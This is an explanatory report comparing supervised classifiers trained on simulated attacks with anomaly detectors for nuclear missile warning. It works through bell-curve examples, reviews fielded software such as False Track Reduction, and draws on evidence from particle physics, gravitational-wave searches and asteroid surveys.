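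A small example shows what this is worth. Suppose one feature describes each event. In normal data it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and in simulated attacks the same curve with mean 3. The false-alarm rate is one in 1,000 per event. The likelihood ratio is

Λ(x) = e^(3x − 4.5)

which rises with x, so the classifier flags every event above a single cutoff. The cutoff that one normal event in 1,000 exceeds is 3.09, and 46.4 percent of the attacks lie above it.

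An anomaly detector doesn't assume that attacks push the feature upward, so it has to divide its false alarms between high and low values. This moves the cutoffs out to 3.29 and −3.29, and the detector catches 38.6 percent of the attacks. In this case, knowing the direction of the signal raises the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

The advantage grows when the detector examines more features. Suppose there are 20 independent features and attacks shift only the first. The likelihood ratio depends only on that feature, so the ideal classifier still detects 46.4 percent of attacks. An anomaly detector that uses the covariance-scaled distance D adds up the squares of all 20 features. For normal events D² averages 20, but ordinary variation in the features means the threshold has to be 45.3 to keep false alarms to one in 1,000. An attack adds only 9 to the average, so most attacks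 stay below the threshold and the detection rate falls to 4.4 percent.

Neyman and Pearson's guarantee applies only if the simulated distribution matches the true one. If real attacks have a mean of −3, the classifier detects fewer than one in a billion because it flags only high values, while the anomaly detector still detects 38.6 percent. The table gives the detection rates for several such cases, all at one false alarm per 1,000 events.

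| Where real attacks lie | Classifier trained on a shift of +3 in the first feature | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, mean +3 | 46.4% | 38.6% |
| One feature, mean +2 | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| One feature, mean −3 | Almost none | 38.6% |
| 20 features, shift of 3 in the first | 46.4% | 4.4% |
| 20 features, shift of 1.5 in the first and 2.6 in another | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| 20 features, shift of 3 in another | 0.1% | 4.4% |

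In the second row, the simulation overstated the size of the signal by half, but the classifier still did better than the anomaly detector. With one feature, the best cutoff is the same for any upward shift, so only the direction has to be right. With 20 features, the real attack can differ quite a lot from the simulated one before the classifier stops doing better. In the fifth row, most of the signal has moved to a feature that the classifier ignores, but the classifier is still slightly better than the anomaly detector.

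The example favors the classifier in one respect, because adding up squares is a poor way to find a signal in a single feature. An anomaly detector that flags an event when any one of the 20 features is extreme would catch about 15 percent of the attacks. That is still only a third of what the ideal classifier catches, and the detector relies on the assumption that an attack will show up strongly in one feature instead of weakly in many.

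### The objection from fallible intelligence

Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, doubt that the simulated distribution of attacks will be close enough to the true one. They argue that an American president should be able to order a delayed response to a nuclear warning, partly because they expect machine learning to make warnings less certain. They reason that real events are so scarce that developers must use simulations, which depend on intelligence about what an adversary's missiles can do. The intelligence can be wrong, public sources contain limited information, and developers may have few real events to check the result against. Any mistake in the intelligence then biases the detector.

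Falcone and colleagues give the example of a model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles, meaning that it fits those examples so closely that it handles new cases badly. Such a model may misclassify the sensor data from a new North Korean missile. They expect this uncertainty to grow as more states acquire nuclear weapons and existing nuclear powers add new types.

Rautenbach (2022) raises a similar worry in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* but describes the shortage more precisely. There are extensive records of launches of older ballistic missiles, but newer, less tested ones may require simulation. This fits the public record better than the claim by Falcone and colleagues that missile launches are infrequent. The archive lacks attacks and flights of missiles that an adversary has barely tested.

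The failure could also go unnoticed. In *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command*, Rautenbach (2022) calls simulated data an "imperfect, short-sighted imitation of world events" and warns that even slightly unfamiliar real data may throw a system off without anyone noticing. He compares this to a dog-breed classifier that labels a picture of a cat "corgi" with 99 percent confidence. The same thing happens in the bell-curve example, where the likelihood ratio for a real attack at −3 is about one in 730,000. A classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks would assign a probability of nearly 1 to there being no attack, and would rate the attack as safer than an average event.

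How far this objection applies to the North Korean missile depends on what the detector is used to determine. A new missile would still be a hot object accelerating along a ballistic path, so a detector is unlikely to misclassify it as a forest fire. It could more easily misclassify the missile as another type or as a space launch, and so give a wrong estimate of where it was going. The objection is strongest for attack assessment, because the simulation there depends on an assumed war plan, and modelers cannot use physics to correct a wrong assumption about how many missiles an enemy would fire first.

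A classifier trained only on real recordings of Russian and Chinese launches could also make the mistake in the North Korean example, so the problem is not specific to simulation. An anomaly detector might usefully flag the new missile as unusual, but it would not identify it as North Korean or as an attack.

### Broader simulations and regular updates

One reply is to simulate many possible attacks instead of the most likely one. In the example with one feature, suppose the engineer does not know which way an attack would move it and gives half the simulated attacks a mean of +3 and the other half −3. The likelihood ratio becomes

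Λ(x) = e^(−4.5) · cosh(3x)

where cosh(3x) is the average of e^(3x) and e^(−3x). It has the same value for x and −x and rises in both directions, so the classifier uses the same two cutoffs as the anomaly detector and detects 38.6 percent of attacks on either side. The engineer has given up eight points of detection on the expected attack to avoid missing the opposite one altogether.

With 20 features, simulating a broad range of attacks lowers the detection rate more, but the classifier still catches more attacks than the distance method. Suppose each simulated attack shifts one of the 20 features, in either direction, with every feature and direction equally likely. By Neyman and Pearson's result, the likelihood ratio does at least as well against this mixture as a detector that looks for one extreme feature, which catches about 15 percent of the attacks. The distance method catches 4.4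 percent. Even the vague assumption that attacks shift only one feature is enough to more than triple the detection rate.

If the engineer keeps widening the family of simulated attacks, it eventually covers every combination of features evenly. By Steinwart and colleagues' argument, the classifier then becomes an anomaly detector with a uniform reference. In practice, the engineer therefore chooses how specific to make the simulated attacks, and can stop at whatever breadth the intelligence supports or mix in a broad "anything else" class.

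The American missile-defense program already simulates threats on a large scale. Its task is interception rather than warning, but both need similar simulated data. DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency taps AI and machine learning* (2022) reported an order for machine-learning models that would quickly produce representations of advanced threats. The supplier, C3 AI (2025), says that it built its flight models from more than 250,000 missile trajectories and its infrared models from over 390 million data points. Its customers can obtain trajectories and infrared signatures for a chosen range of missile characteristics. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure the amount of data, not the variety of missiles it covers. Even 250,000 variations on known designs may not represent a missile that works differently. For instance, varying the exhaust speed of a simulated ballistic missile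 will never produce a weapon that glides and turns.

The simulation also does not have to get every detail of a missile right. In *Machine learning–enabled missile system characterisation*, Larkin, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data from 8,000 ballistic trajectories to infer a missile's design from its path. The network recovered some design parameters more accurately than others, and they attribute part of the difficulty to ambiguities inherent in the task. If different designs can produce nearly the same path, a simulation based on the wrong design may still produce an accurate track.

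The other reply is to update the simulations whenever an adversary reveals something new. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Safeguarding skies* describes how this works for radar. The laboratory analyzed sensor data on hundreds of missile threats, including missiles that Iran and the Houthis had fired in the Middle East. From this data it built a model of missile radar signatures that obeys physical constraints and covers a broad range of possible missile configurations. The Missile Defense Agency and its contractors can now use the model to generate large sets of signatures for training and testing classifiers. This combines both replies, because the model is based on real launches and uses physics to cover missiles that nobody has fired. The laboratory expects this to make defenses more robust but has not published detection rates.

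Updating works best for weapons that adversaries test or use often. Analysts have gathered a lot of data on Iran's missiles in a few years. A state that expects its tests to improve an enemy's detector has a reason to test a new missile rarely, or to save the missile's most unusual features for a war.

Someone therefore has to record what each version of the simulation covers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, says the missile-defense program needs an accredited set of simulations with "well understood and documented limitations". For a warning detector, the record would list the missiles, launch areas and salvo sizes in the training attacks. If intelligence reported a new missile outside those limits, engineers would know before any launch that a low score from the detector could not be trusted for that missile.

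## The case for real launches and combined designs

The archive already holds thousands of real launches, and one detector can learn from those launches, ordinary background and simulated attacks. On this view, engineers don't have to choose between learning normal activity and learning simulated attacks. Software can learn from real launches to tell missiles from everything else. To help judge whether a launch is an attack, engineers can use a combined design, which adds examples of attacks or launches to a model of normal data.

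### A filter trained on real tracks

The clearest public case from missile warning is False Track Reduction, software that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force. The idea won $3 million of its $5.4 million budget in an internal competition, according to Sodders. The software is a supervised classifier trained to separate real tracks from false ones, using examples of both from operational logs. It assesses dozens of features of each track in real time, including motion, speed and altitude.

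In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the developers found that the software could remove 80 percent of the false tracks without discarding any real events. That would leave about 240 false tracks for each real event instead of about 1,200. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, the crews would have about 43 a day to deal with instead of 214, and nearly all of the 43 would still be false. The article doesn't say how many of the tracks in the study were real. At the usual ratio there would have been only about 83, too few to prove much about how often the software would discard a real event.

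Other accounts of the software differ slightly. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page calls it a "concept" and gives a 70 percent reduction, which would leave about 360 false tracks per real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, applies the 80 percent figure to tracks from the satellites in geosynchronous orbit. The Space-Based Infrared System also has sensors in other orbits, which might explain the difference, but this explanation appears in neither source.

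The classifier in False Track Reduction separates missiles from false tracks, but it doesn't identify attacks. A missile on a test flight and the first missile of a nuclear attack both belong in its "real" class. Had it been in use in March 1980, it should have kept all four of the Soviet training missiles, and officers would still have had to work out where they were going. Some real tracks in the archive come from attacks. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the Iranian strikes of 2024, which the same satellites detected, as the largest missile attacks in history. But a classifier trained with those missiles and test flights in the same class doesn't learn to tell them apart.

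Developers also have to keep the examples current. In a January 2024 C4ISRNET interview, John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, "we then have to take those and add them to the training scenarios". Engineers can add recordings of a new missile once it has flown within view of the satellites. Before then they would need to simulate it, so even a classifier built on real tracks may eventually need some simulated ones.

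It is unclear what happens to a track that the software rates as false. According to Sodders, the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see. Stengel said the system would flag a track that "doesn't seem like a real missile" but still show it to the operator for a human decision. Perhaps the software removes the obvious false tracks and shows the doubtful ones. If it showed every track, the crew would have better labels but just as many tracks to look at. If it hid some, nobody would notice a real missile among them until another sensor picked it up.

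The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025 but appears not to have publicly announced doing so. A different company, SciTec, developed the FORGE software that a warning squadron accepted in September 2025. Space Systems Command's announcement of that acceptance does not mention False Track Reduction. The Space Force may have put the filter into the older ground system without announcing it, built something similar into FORGE, or dropped it.

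Such a filter is probably still needed. Stengel expected more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks, and a fivefold increase would cancel an 80 percent cut. Missile-defense radars have a similar problem. Inknowvation, a database of small-business research awards, lists a contract of about $1.5 million for the company TSC to develop machine-learning methods for radars that track harmless objects by mistake.

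### One formula for both approaches

For attack assessment there are no real examples of a nuclear attack to put in the second class. Engineers can still combine the two approaches by writing the model of an attack as a weighted sum:

p(x | attack) = (1 − w) · [a₁s₁(x) + a₂s₂(x) + …] + w · u(x)

Each s is the distribution of sensor data from one family of simulated attacks, such as a salvo of land-based missiles or a launch from submarines. The weights a₁, a₂ and so on add up to one and reflect how plausible each family is. The last term, u(x), is a broad distribution over everything the sensors could record, and w is its share of the total weight. The detector then computes the likelihood ratio as before.

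When w is 0, the detector is a classifier that relies entirely on simulated attacks. When w is 1, the numerator is only the broad spread, so the detector flags whatever is rare in normal data relative to that spread. This is anomaly detection as Steinwart and colleagues define it. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this kind with a single family of known anomalies and a uniform spread, and points out that ordinary anomaly detection is a special case.

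In the bell-curve example, where normal data have a mean of 0 and simulated attacks a mean of +3, the pure simulation model gives a reading of −4 a likelihood ratio of about 7 in 100 million, so the detector treats it as extremely safe. If the engineer takes 1 percent of the weight from the simulation and spreads it evenly from −10 to 10, the spread adds 1 percent of 0.05, or 0.0005, to the attack density at −4. Normal data have a density of about 0.000134 there, so the ratio rises to about 3.7 and the reading becomes evidence for an attack.

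However, a ratio of 3.7 would not raise an alert. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the threshold in this example is a ratio of about 117, and a negative reading has to be below about −4.8 to reach it. The table shows how the detection rate at that false-alarm rate varies with the weight.

| Weight on the broad spread | Expected attack (mean +3) | Opposite attack (mean −3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.4% | Almost none |
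| 1% | 46.4% | 3.7% |
| 10% | 46.3% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 38.6% | 38.6% |

Putting half the weight on the broad spread lowers detection of the expected attack by about one percentage point, and the detector catches more than a fifth of the attacks that are the exact opposite of what was simulated.

The weight is a guess about unknown attacks. Recordings of normal activity cannot supply it, since they contain no attacks. Testing on simulated attacks will not help either, because the simulation describes its own attacks perfectly, so the best weight in such a test is always zero. The engineer has to judge how likely an enemy is to do something outside every simulated family. In the one-feature example, a rough judgment is good enough, since any weight from 1 to 50 percent protects against the opposite attack with little loss in performance.

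With more features, the shape of the spread matters more than its weight. Suppose there are 20 features and the engineer spreads 1 percent of the weight evenly from −10 to 10 in all of them. That range contains so many combinations that almost none of the weight falls near any one of them. If the expected attack still shifts only the first feature, an event that looks ordinary in that feature needs a squared distance D² of about 102 to reach the threshold, compared with 45.3 for the plain anomaly detector. An unforeseen attack that shifts another feature by 3 has an average D² of only 29, so the broad spread is almost useless against it.

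Narrowing the spread would make the detector more sensitive but would bring back assumptions about attacks, as with the reference distribution in anomaly detection. A broad spread gives every possible surprise some weight, but each share is tiny, so it offers little protection against any one of them.

### Training an anomaly detector with known outliers

An engineer can put the same idea into practice without writing down any distributions, by showing an anomaly detector some examples of what is not normal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested this on photographs and text. They started with networks that sorted ordinary examples into categories, and scored an example as anomalous when the network gave no category a high probability. They then trained the networks further on a large collection of unrelated examples, called outliers.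 Training minimized a sum of two errors:

total error = error on ordinary data + λ · error on outliers

The second error is small when the network divides its probability for an outlier evenly among the categories. λ, which was 0.5 for photographs, sets how much the outliers count, and its role is similar to that of w.

The method worked on kinds of outliers absent from the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues set each threshold to catch 95 percent of the test outliers. With the method, the share of ordinary photographs that caused a false alarm fell from 34.9 to 9.5 percent for a network trained on ten kinds of object, and from 66.3 to 14.0 percent for one trained on 200 kinds. A network trained on house numbers and exposed to natural photographs could then pick out emojis.

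These networks are old, and their false-alarm rates are far too high for missile warning. At 6,500 events a month, a 9.5 percent rate would produce more than 600 false alarms. The best rate, 0.1 percent on house numbers, would produce six or seven. However, the outliers used in training did not have to resemble those in the test, and that finding might carry over to missile warning.

The outliers did have to be varied and realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ordinary images, the network memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. A missile-attack detector could likewise memorize a simulator's quirks. Real outliers are easier to find for photographs than for missile attacks. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that researchers can download or curate data unlike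 their training data, but missile-attack researchers have no unfamiliar attacks to download.

The recordings of the Iranian strikes are one possible source of real outliers. Engineers could label those salvos as events the detector should flag, instead of counting them as normal or leaving them out. The detector would then raise alerts in regional wars by design, which is useful for warning troops but would add false alarms to a system meant to detect only nuclear attacks.

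Lau and colleagues tested the opposite addition, starting with a classifier and supplementing its training data with random anomalies spread evenly over the feature range. They argue that a classifier trained with only one kind of anomaly can label other kinds as normal. For example, if all the sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure, the classifier may label a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as healthy.

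Their results on computer-network traffic fit this argument. They trained a classifier on normal traffic and one kind of cyberattack, then tested it on other kinds. Their score, which runs from 0 to 1, summarizes the share of alerts that are correct as the threshold varies. On attacks that flood a server with requests, the classifier scored 0.35, below the 0.43 expected from random guessing. Adding random anomalies raised the score to 0.79. On scans that probe a network for weaknesses, the same change raised the score from 0.18 to 0.65.

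Across five datasets, which also covered medical records, manufacturing defects and harmful text, the random anomalies improved detection of 19 of the 24 unknown types. Lau and colleagues also found improvements on five of the seven known types. The random anomalies could help even when there were many features. For photographs of faulty cables, which had 1,024 features each, the score rose from 0.80 to 0.87. The calculation with 20 features was for a detector that computes the likelihood ratio exactly. A neural network doesn't do that, so the calculation can't predict how much a network will gain.

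Random anomalies did not help every method on every type of attack. Deep SAD trains a neural network to place normal cases close to a central point and known anomalies far from it, and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score. Adding random anomalies lowered its score from 0.90 to 0.84 on the flooding attacks but raised it from 0.39 to 0.52 on attempts to gain remote access to a computer. Deep SAD already learns where normal data lie, which may be why the random anomalies helped it less.

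Lau and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, their network approaches the best possible classifier as the training data grow. The guarantee depends on the smallest of three samples: normal cases, known anomalies and random anomalies. A missile-warning team could simulate as many of both kinds of anomaly as it liked. But "best possible" here means best for that mixture of anomalies, so the proof does not show that the mixture resembles a real attack.

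Evidence from particle physics is closer to missile warning because physicists also simulate the examples of what they are looking for. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of compressing collision data. One used only ordinary processes, while the other also used labelled simulations of hypothetical new ones. Including the labelled simulations almost always made the search more sensitive.

They then withheld some of the examples. Removing a single mass of a hypothetical particle made almost no difference as long as other masses of the same kind remained. Removing a whole family of processes raised the smallest production rate that the search could rule out from 1.47 to 3.24 femtobarns, making the search less than half as sensitive. It still did better than the best simple rule, whose limit was 4.34 femtobarns. In missile warning, the first test would be like meeting a familiar missile with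 an unfamiliar range, and the second like meeting a new type of weapon.

Only part of this design suits missile warning. Its last stage trains a classifier to tell the new data from the expected background. With too few signal events, that classifier becomes almost random. One sensitivity test had about 730 signal events among more than 500,000 others, but a warning crew may have only a few tracks when it must first state its confidence.

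### Two detectors in a row or side by side

Another way to combine the approaches is a two-stage design, in which an anomaly detector picks out unusual events and a classifier then identifies which of those look like attacks. The classifier has fewer events to process, and it can rule out a new commercial rocket that the first stage flagged.

The weakness is that each stage can discard attacks the other would have kept. In the example with 20 features, a lenient first stage that passes on 1 percent of harmless events would pass on only about 16 percent of the expected attacks, because most of them do not look unusual overall. The pair can't detect more than that 16 percent, however good the second stage is. The classifier alone catches 46.4 percent with one false alarm per 1,000 events. An unforeseen attack may pass the anomaly stage easily, but the classifier may then discard it because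 it doesn't resemble anything learned from simulation.

Reversing the order does not remove the problem. False Track Reduction would run early in the processing, before attack assessment. If it discarded a new weapon's track because the track resembled a reflection, a later anomaly detector would never receive that track.

Another reason for caution is that combining two reasonable methods does not guarantee a good result. Lau and colleagues tested nine designs in which an anomaly detector first decided whether a case belonged to any class in the training data, and a classifier then separated normal cases from known anomalies. All nine consistently performed no better than chance. However, none of the tests involved missile tracks, and a different two-stage design might do better.

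Running the detectors side by side avoids this, because both examine every event. It need not add delay either, since neither detector has to wait for the other. Delay matters because the Pentagon's request for new software, as Peck reports, allows at most five seconds, and preferably two, between the arrival of data and the display of results.

Using both detectors adds false alarms, since each produces its own. Suppose an alert from either one is enough, and each gets half of the total allowance of one false alarm per 1,000 events. In the example with 20 features, the pair would catch about 40 percent of the expected attacks, compared with 46.4 percent for the classifier alone. If the attacks shifted a different feature by the same amount, the pair would catch about 3 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for the classifier. Cheng and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they compare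 their method with 13 simple rules based on six kinds of measurement. For each rule, they take the probability of getting its result by chance and multiply it by six, because testing several rules makes it more likely that one will give a striking result.

The designers also need a rule for disagreement:

| | Unusual compared with normal data | Ordinary compared with normal data |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles a simulated attack** | Both detectors raise an alert | Only the classifier raises an alert |
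| **Does not resemble one** | Only the anomaly detector raises an alert | Neither raises an alert |

A salvo of familiar missiles could fall in the upper right cell if each track looked ordinary, so requiring both detectors to agree would be dangerous because it could miss the attack. The lower left cell is harder to handle because it would contain most harmless novelties, such as a rocket from a new spaceport, along with any attack that the simulation's designers failed to imagine. Ignoring these events would make the anomaly detector pointless, but treating them all as attacks would bring back all of its false alarms. A compromise would be to show them to the warning officer as unfamiliar without calling them attacks, much as Stengel expects False Track Reduction to pass doubtful tracks to a human.

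## Which approach finds signals nobody expected

Supporters of anomaly detection expect it to catch new kinds of attack that a classifier trained on simulations would miss. The bell-curve calculations show that this can happen, but in one case with 20 features, the anomaly detector did better than the classifier and still missed more than 95 percent of the attacks.

No public experiment appears to compare the two approaches on missile-warning data. The best substitutes come from particle physics and astronomy, where researchers have plenty of background data but only simulated examples of many signals they are looking for. A fair comparison would use real background data, hold both detectors to the same false-alarm rate, and test them on signals absent from both training sets. Most published comparisons don't meet all three conditions.

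### A particle heavier or lighter than expected

A calorimeter is a particle detector that absorbs incoming particles and records where they deposit their energy. A photon that enters one sets off a cascade of further particles, called a shower.

In *Anomaly detection with flow-based fast calorimeter simulators* (2023), Krause, Nachman and colleagues trained an anomaly detector on showers from single photons, the ordinary events. The signal was an invisible hypothetical particle that decays into two photons. The detector is a neural network that uses the energy in 504 small cells to estimate how probable a shower would be if a single photon had caused it. For comparison, they trained two classifiers, each on 100,000 ordinary showers and 100,000 showers from the hypothetical particle. They trained one on a light version of the particle and the other on a version a thousand times heavier, then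 tested both classifiers on both versions.

| | Tested on the light particle | Tested on the heavy particle |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier trained on the light particle** | Classifier better | Anomaly detector clearly better |
| **Classifier trained on the heavy particle** | Anomaly detector no better | Classifier better |

The classifier always did better on the particle it had trained on. Its performance on the other particle depended on what the two had in common. Photons from a heavy particle fly apart at a wide angle and can leave two separate patches of energy. Photons from a light particle travel almost side by side, so they look like a single photon unless the particle decays inside the calorimeter. In that case, the shower starts late and the first layer may stay empty.

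The heavy particle's two patches are conspicuous, and the anomaly detector got its best results on that particle. The classifier trained on the light particle did poorly on the heavy one because its training examples included no showers with two patches. A classifier can therefore miss even a signal that looks nothing like normal data. The classifier trained on the heavy particle probably worked adequately on the light one because some of the showers in its training examples also started late.

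The anomaly detector was weaker on late showers. Krause and colleagues suspect this is because they added a little random noise to every cell when preparing the data, so the first layer was never quite empty. Treating empty layers differently did not help.

The anomaly detector also did about as well as guessing on one of the 12 combinations of mass and lifetime. The particle with that mass and lifetime decayed before it reached the calorimeter, and its photons had not yet spread apart when they arrived. An anomaly detector can miss a signal that is new to researchers if the signal resembles normal data. In missile warning, a new missile with the same burn time, brightness and trajectory as an old one would be equally hard to detect this way.

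The experiment used simulated ordinary showers, so it never tested the anomaly detector on background that differed from its training data. It also tested only unfamiliar signals that were variations on one particle. Krause and colleagues expect that a classifier trained on all of their signals would beat the anomaly detector on every one. They argue for anomaly detection on the grounds that nobody can list every possible signal in advance.

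### Searching for gravitational waves with and without templates

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space from events such as the collision of two black holes. The two American LIGO observatories, about 3,000 km apart, look for them amid constant noise and brief instrument faults called glitches.

Before September 2015, gravitational-wave researchers were in a similar position to missile-warning engineers. They had plenty of real background data and good physical simulations, but no recording of the signal. They used template searches, which compare the data with simulated waveforms, and general searches, which look for any burst of energy that appears in both observatories.

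The general search was the first to flag GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, within three minutes. A template search later found it with greater statistical significance. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (2016) reports these figures.

The researchers shifted one observatory's data in time relative to the other's to find out how often noise alone could produce such a signal. A gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the two sites, so any match found after a larger shift must be a coincidence. They repeated this with many shifts, which gave them the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of years of background from 16 days of recordings.

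| Search | Background examined | Noise events at least as strong | False-alarm rate | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template search | 608,000 years | 0 | Less than 1 in 203,000 years | More than 5.1 sigma |
| General search, rising frequency only | 67,400 years | 0 | Less than 1 in 22,500 years | More than 4.6 sigma |
| General search, no such restriction | 67,400 years | 4 | 1 in 8,400 years | 4.4 sigma |

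The false-alarm rates include a correction for dividing each search into two or three classes. A higher sigma means that noise is less likely to produce such a result, and physicists usually require five sigma before claiming a discovery.

Neither search in the first two rows found a noise event as strong as the signal, so the gap between their limits mostly reflects how much background the researchers examined, not the benefit of templates. The last row allows a better comparison. The general search had four noise events in 67,400 years. At that rate, one would expect about 36 in 608,000 years, but the template search had none. Knowing the signal's shape made noise much less likely to be mistaken for it. Requiring only that the frequency rise over time, as it does when two black holes spiral together, removed all four noise events from the general search.

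GW150914 is good evidence that a simulation can describe a signal nobody has recorded. It is weaker evidence about unexpected signals, because physicists had predicted black hole mergers and had templates for them. A completely unforeseen burst would have had no template to confirm it. The timing is also less encouraging for missile warning than it sounds. On Blair's schedule, only three minutes pass between the satellite's detection of a launch and the first statement of confidence, so a slower confirmation would come too late to inform that statement.

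### The cost of tuning a detector to one signal

The later paper *GWAK* (Raikman, Moreno and colleagues, 2023) measured how training for one signal affects the detection of others, using about 71 minutes of real LIGO recordings from April 2019. It trained five autoencoders, networks that compress and rebuild data. One learned quiet background, one learned glitches, and the other three learned simulated black-hole mergers and two types of simple pulse. The detector measures how closely each rebuilt version matches the original, then combines these results with two measures of agreement between the observatories in a weighted sum of 12 numbers.

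One test replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network trained only to separate black-hole mergers from background. The network detected more mergers than the weighted sum did, but significantly fewer signals of every other kind. The comparison is useful because both versions used the same autoencoders and the same real background. It doesn't show how a pure anomaly detector would have done, since the weighted sum also relied on simulated signals.

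Raikman and colleagues also tested the weighted-sum version on signals from collapsing stars and on bursts of random noise common to both observatories. It had no autoencoder for either kind. It could detect them, but they had to be stronger than the familiar signals. At one false alarm an hour, a collapsing star had to produce a signal about 22 times as strong as the noise. The researchers had used examples of both kinds when they chose the 12 weights, so the signals were not wholly unseen.

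They then compared their results with published ones for MLy, a supervised classifier trained on simulated noise bursts. The two performed similarly on mergers and simple pulses, but MLy was better on noise bursts and collapsing stars. Raikman and colleagues attribute this to its training on noise bursts. These bursts have no characteristic shape, so a classifier has to learn the one feature they share with any real gravitational wave, their presence in both observatories' recordings. A supervised classifier may therefore do well on unfamiliar signals if its simulated examples are deliberately given few fixed features. For missile warning, this would mean simulating salvos with random sizes, launch areas and timing, and requiring only that the missiles can reach their targets.

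*The Wavelet Detection Filter* (Cuoco, 2026) describes a general search for gravitational waves that analyzes each stretch of data in ten different ways and keeps the strongest result. This makes the search sensitive to many shapes of signal, but it also makes noise more likely to produce a high score. Cuoco measures the background with the same ten-way search, so the false-alarm rate accounts for this. Without using any templates, the software found GW250114, a known gravitational wave, as the loudest event in the stretch of data she examined.

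Cuoco also trained two versions of the network that ranks possible signals, one with simulated signals and one with accidental coincidences alone. She compared their rankings fairly, at equal false-alarm rates. But the simulated signals were in simulated noise, while the accidental coincidences came from real recordings, so any difference in performance could come from the noise as well as from the signals.

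### Training on many kinds of signal

Particle colliders smash protons together and record what comes out. Physicists search those records for traces of new particles, which would appear in only a tiny share of the collisions.

Physicists can prepare for unknown particles by training a classifier on a very wide range of simulated ones. Nachman describes an early example, anti-QCD tagging, in which physicists simulated signals with no preferred particle mass, so the classifier had to learn general features, such as how many branches a spray of particles has. It was less sensitive than a dedicated search to that search's target, but such methods can be more sensitive to signals that no dedicated search has targeted.

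Li, Nachman and Noll (2026), in *Signal-Aware Contrastive Latent Spaces for Anomaly Detection*, tested directly how much it helps to include simulated signals when the real one is of a different kind. They trained a network to compress each collision into six numbers so that collisions from the same process ended up close together and those from different processes far apart. The training data included ordinary processes and eight groups of hypothetical ones. They then repeated the training under three harder conditions:

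- without one mass of a hypothetical particle;
- without a whole hypothetical process, at every mass;
- without any hypothetical processes.

After the compression, the same anomaly search looked for collisions that did not fit the expected background.

Leaving one mass out of training made almost no difference. Leaving out a whole process usually made the search less sensitive to that process, but it generally remained better than a search trained on ordinary processes alone. For most of the signals tested, the search could still raise a signal from below one sigma to the discovery threshold.

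Cheng and colleagues' search also kept some of its sensitivity to a family of processes withheld from training. They report that training on more kinds of signal generally improves performance on kinds that were left out. The version trained without hypothetical signals was less stable, because separate training runs could produce noticeably different compressed data. In missile warning, two detectors trained this way on the same archive might disagree about which unfamiliar launches to flag.

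Labelled examples mattered less for signals with one obvious feature. For some processes that produce electrons or muons, for instance, a simple rule did nearly as well as the machine-learning methods. A simple rule might also work for a launch of a hundred missiles at once, since the count alone would make it stand out.

These two studies support combined designs more than they support classifiers. Both versions in each study ended with a search for departures from the background, and neither study included an ordinary classifier that could only recognize the signals in its training data. All the collisions were simulated, and Li and colleagues warn that differences between simulated and recorded collisions could distort the compressed data. That distortion would affect the step that uses the simulated signals, but the later comparison with background could still use real data.

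### Anomaly detectors differ in what they miss

Each comparison so far used one or two anomaly detectors, but the choice of detector can matter as much as the choice between anomaly detection and classification. The evidence comes from a planned survey by the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which should find more than five million new asteroids, comets and other objects in the Solar System. Astronomers cannot inspect them all, so they want software to pick out the strange ones.

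In *The weird and the wonderful in our Solar System*, Rogers, Lintott and colleagues (2024) tested nine standard anomaly detectors on a simulation of the survey. They described each object by five features of its orbit and color. They mixed 50,000 ordinary objects with up to 1,000 artificial anomalies of each of three kinds: scattered oddities, new clusters of similar objects, and unusual members of known families. The table gives the F1 scores of three of the detectors. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct.

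| Detector | Scattered oddities | New clusters | Unusual family members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Isolation forest | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Histogram | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The nearest-neighbor detector was the best of the nine at finding scattered anomalies but useless at finding new clusters. It measures how far an object is from the objects most like it, and members of a new cluster probably looked ordinary because they were close to one another. A salvo of identical new missiles could escape detection in the same way if the software compared each missile with the rest of the salvo. Engineers can avoid this failure by comparing new tracks only with past recordings, but they would still have to choose a detector without knowing what kind of anomaly an attack would be.

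Rogers and colleagues also asked how many labelled anomalies a classifier would need to compete with anomaly detectors. With 40 examples of scattered anomalies, it reached 95 percent of the best detector's F1 score. It needed 57 to reach 95 percent on a second measure, the average of the detection rate and the share of ordinary objects left unflagged. They tested the classifier only on the kind of anomaly it had trained on, and warn that classifiers can completely miss kinds that are absent from the training data.

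They suggest a cycle in which an anomaly detector finds the first strange objects, a person picks out the interesting ones, and a classifier learns to find more. This could work in missile warning for new commercial rockets or new sources of false tracks, because a few dozen examples might accumulate within months. It could not work for nuclear attacks, because there are no real examples to start from.

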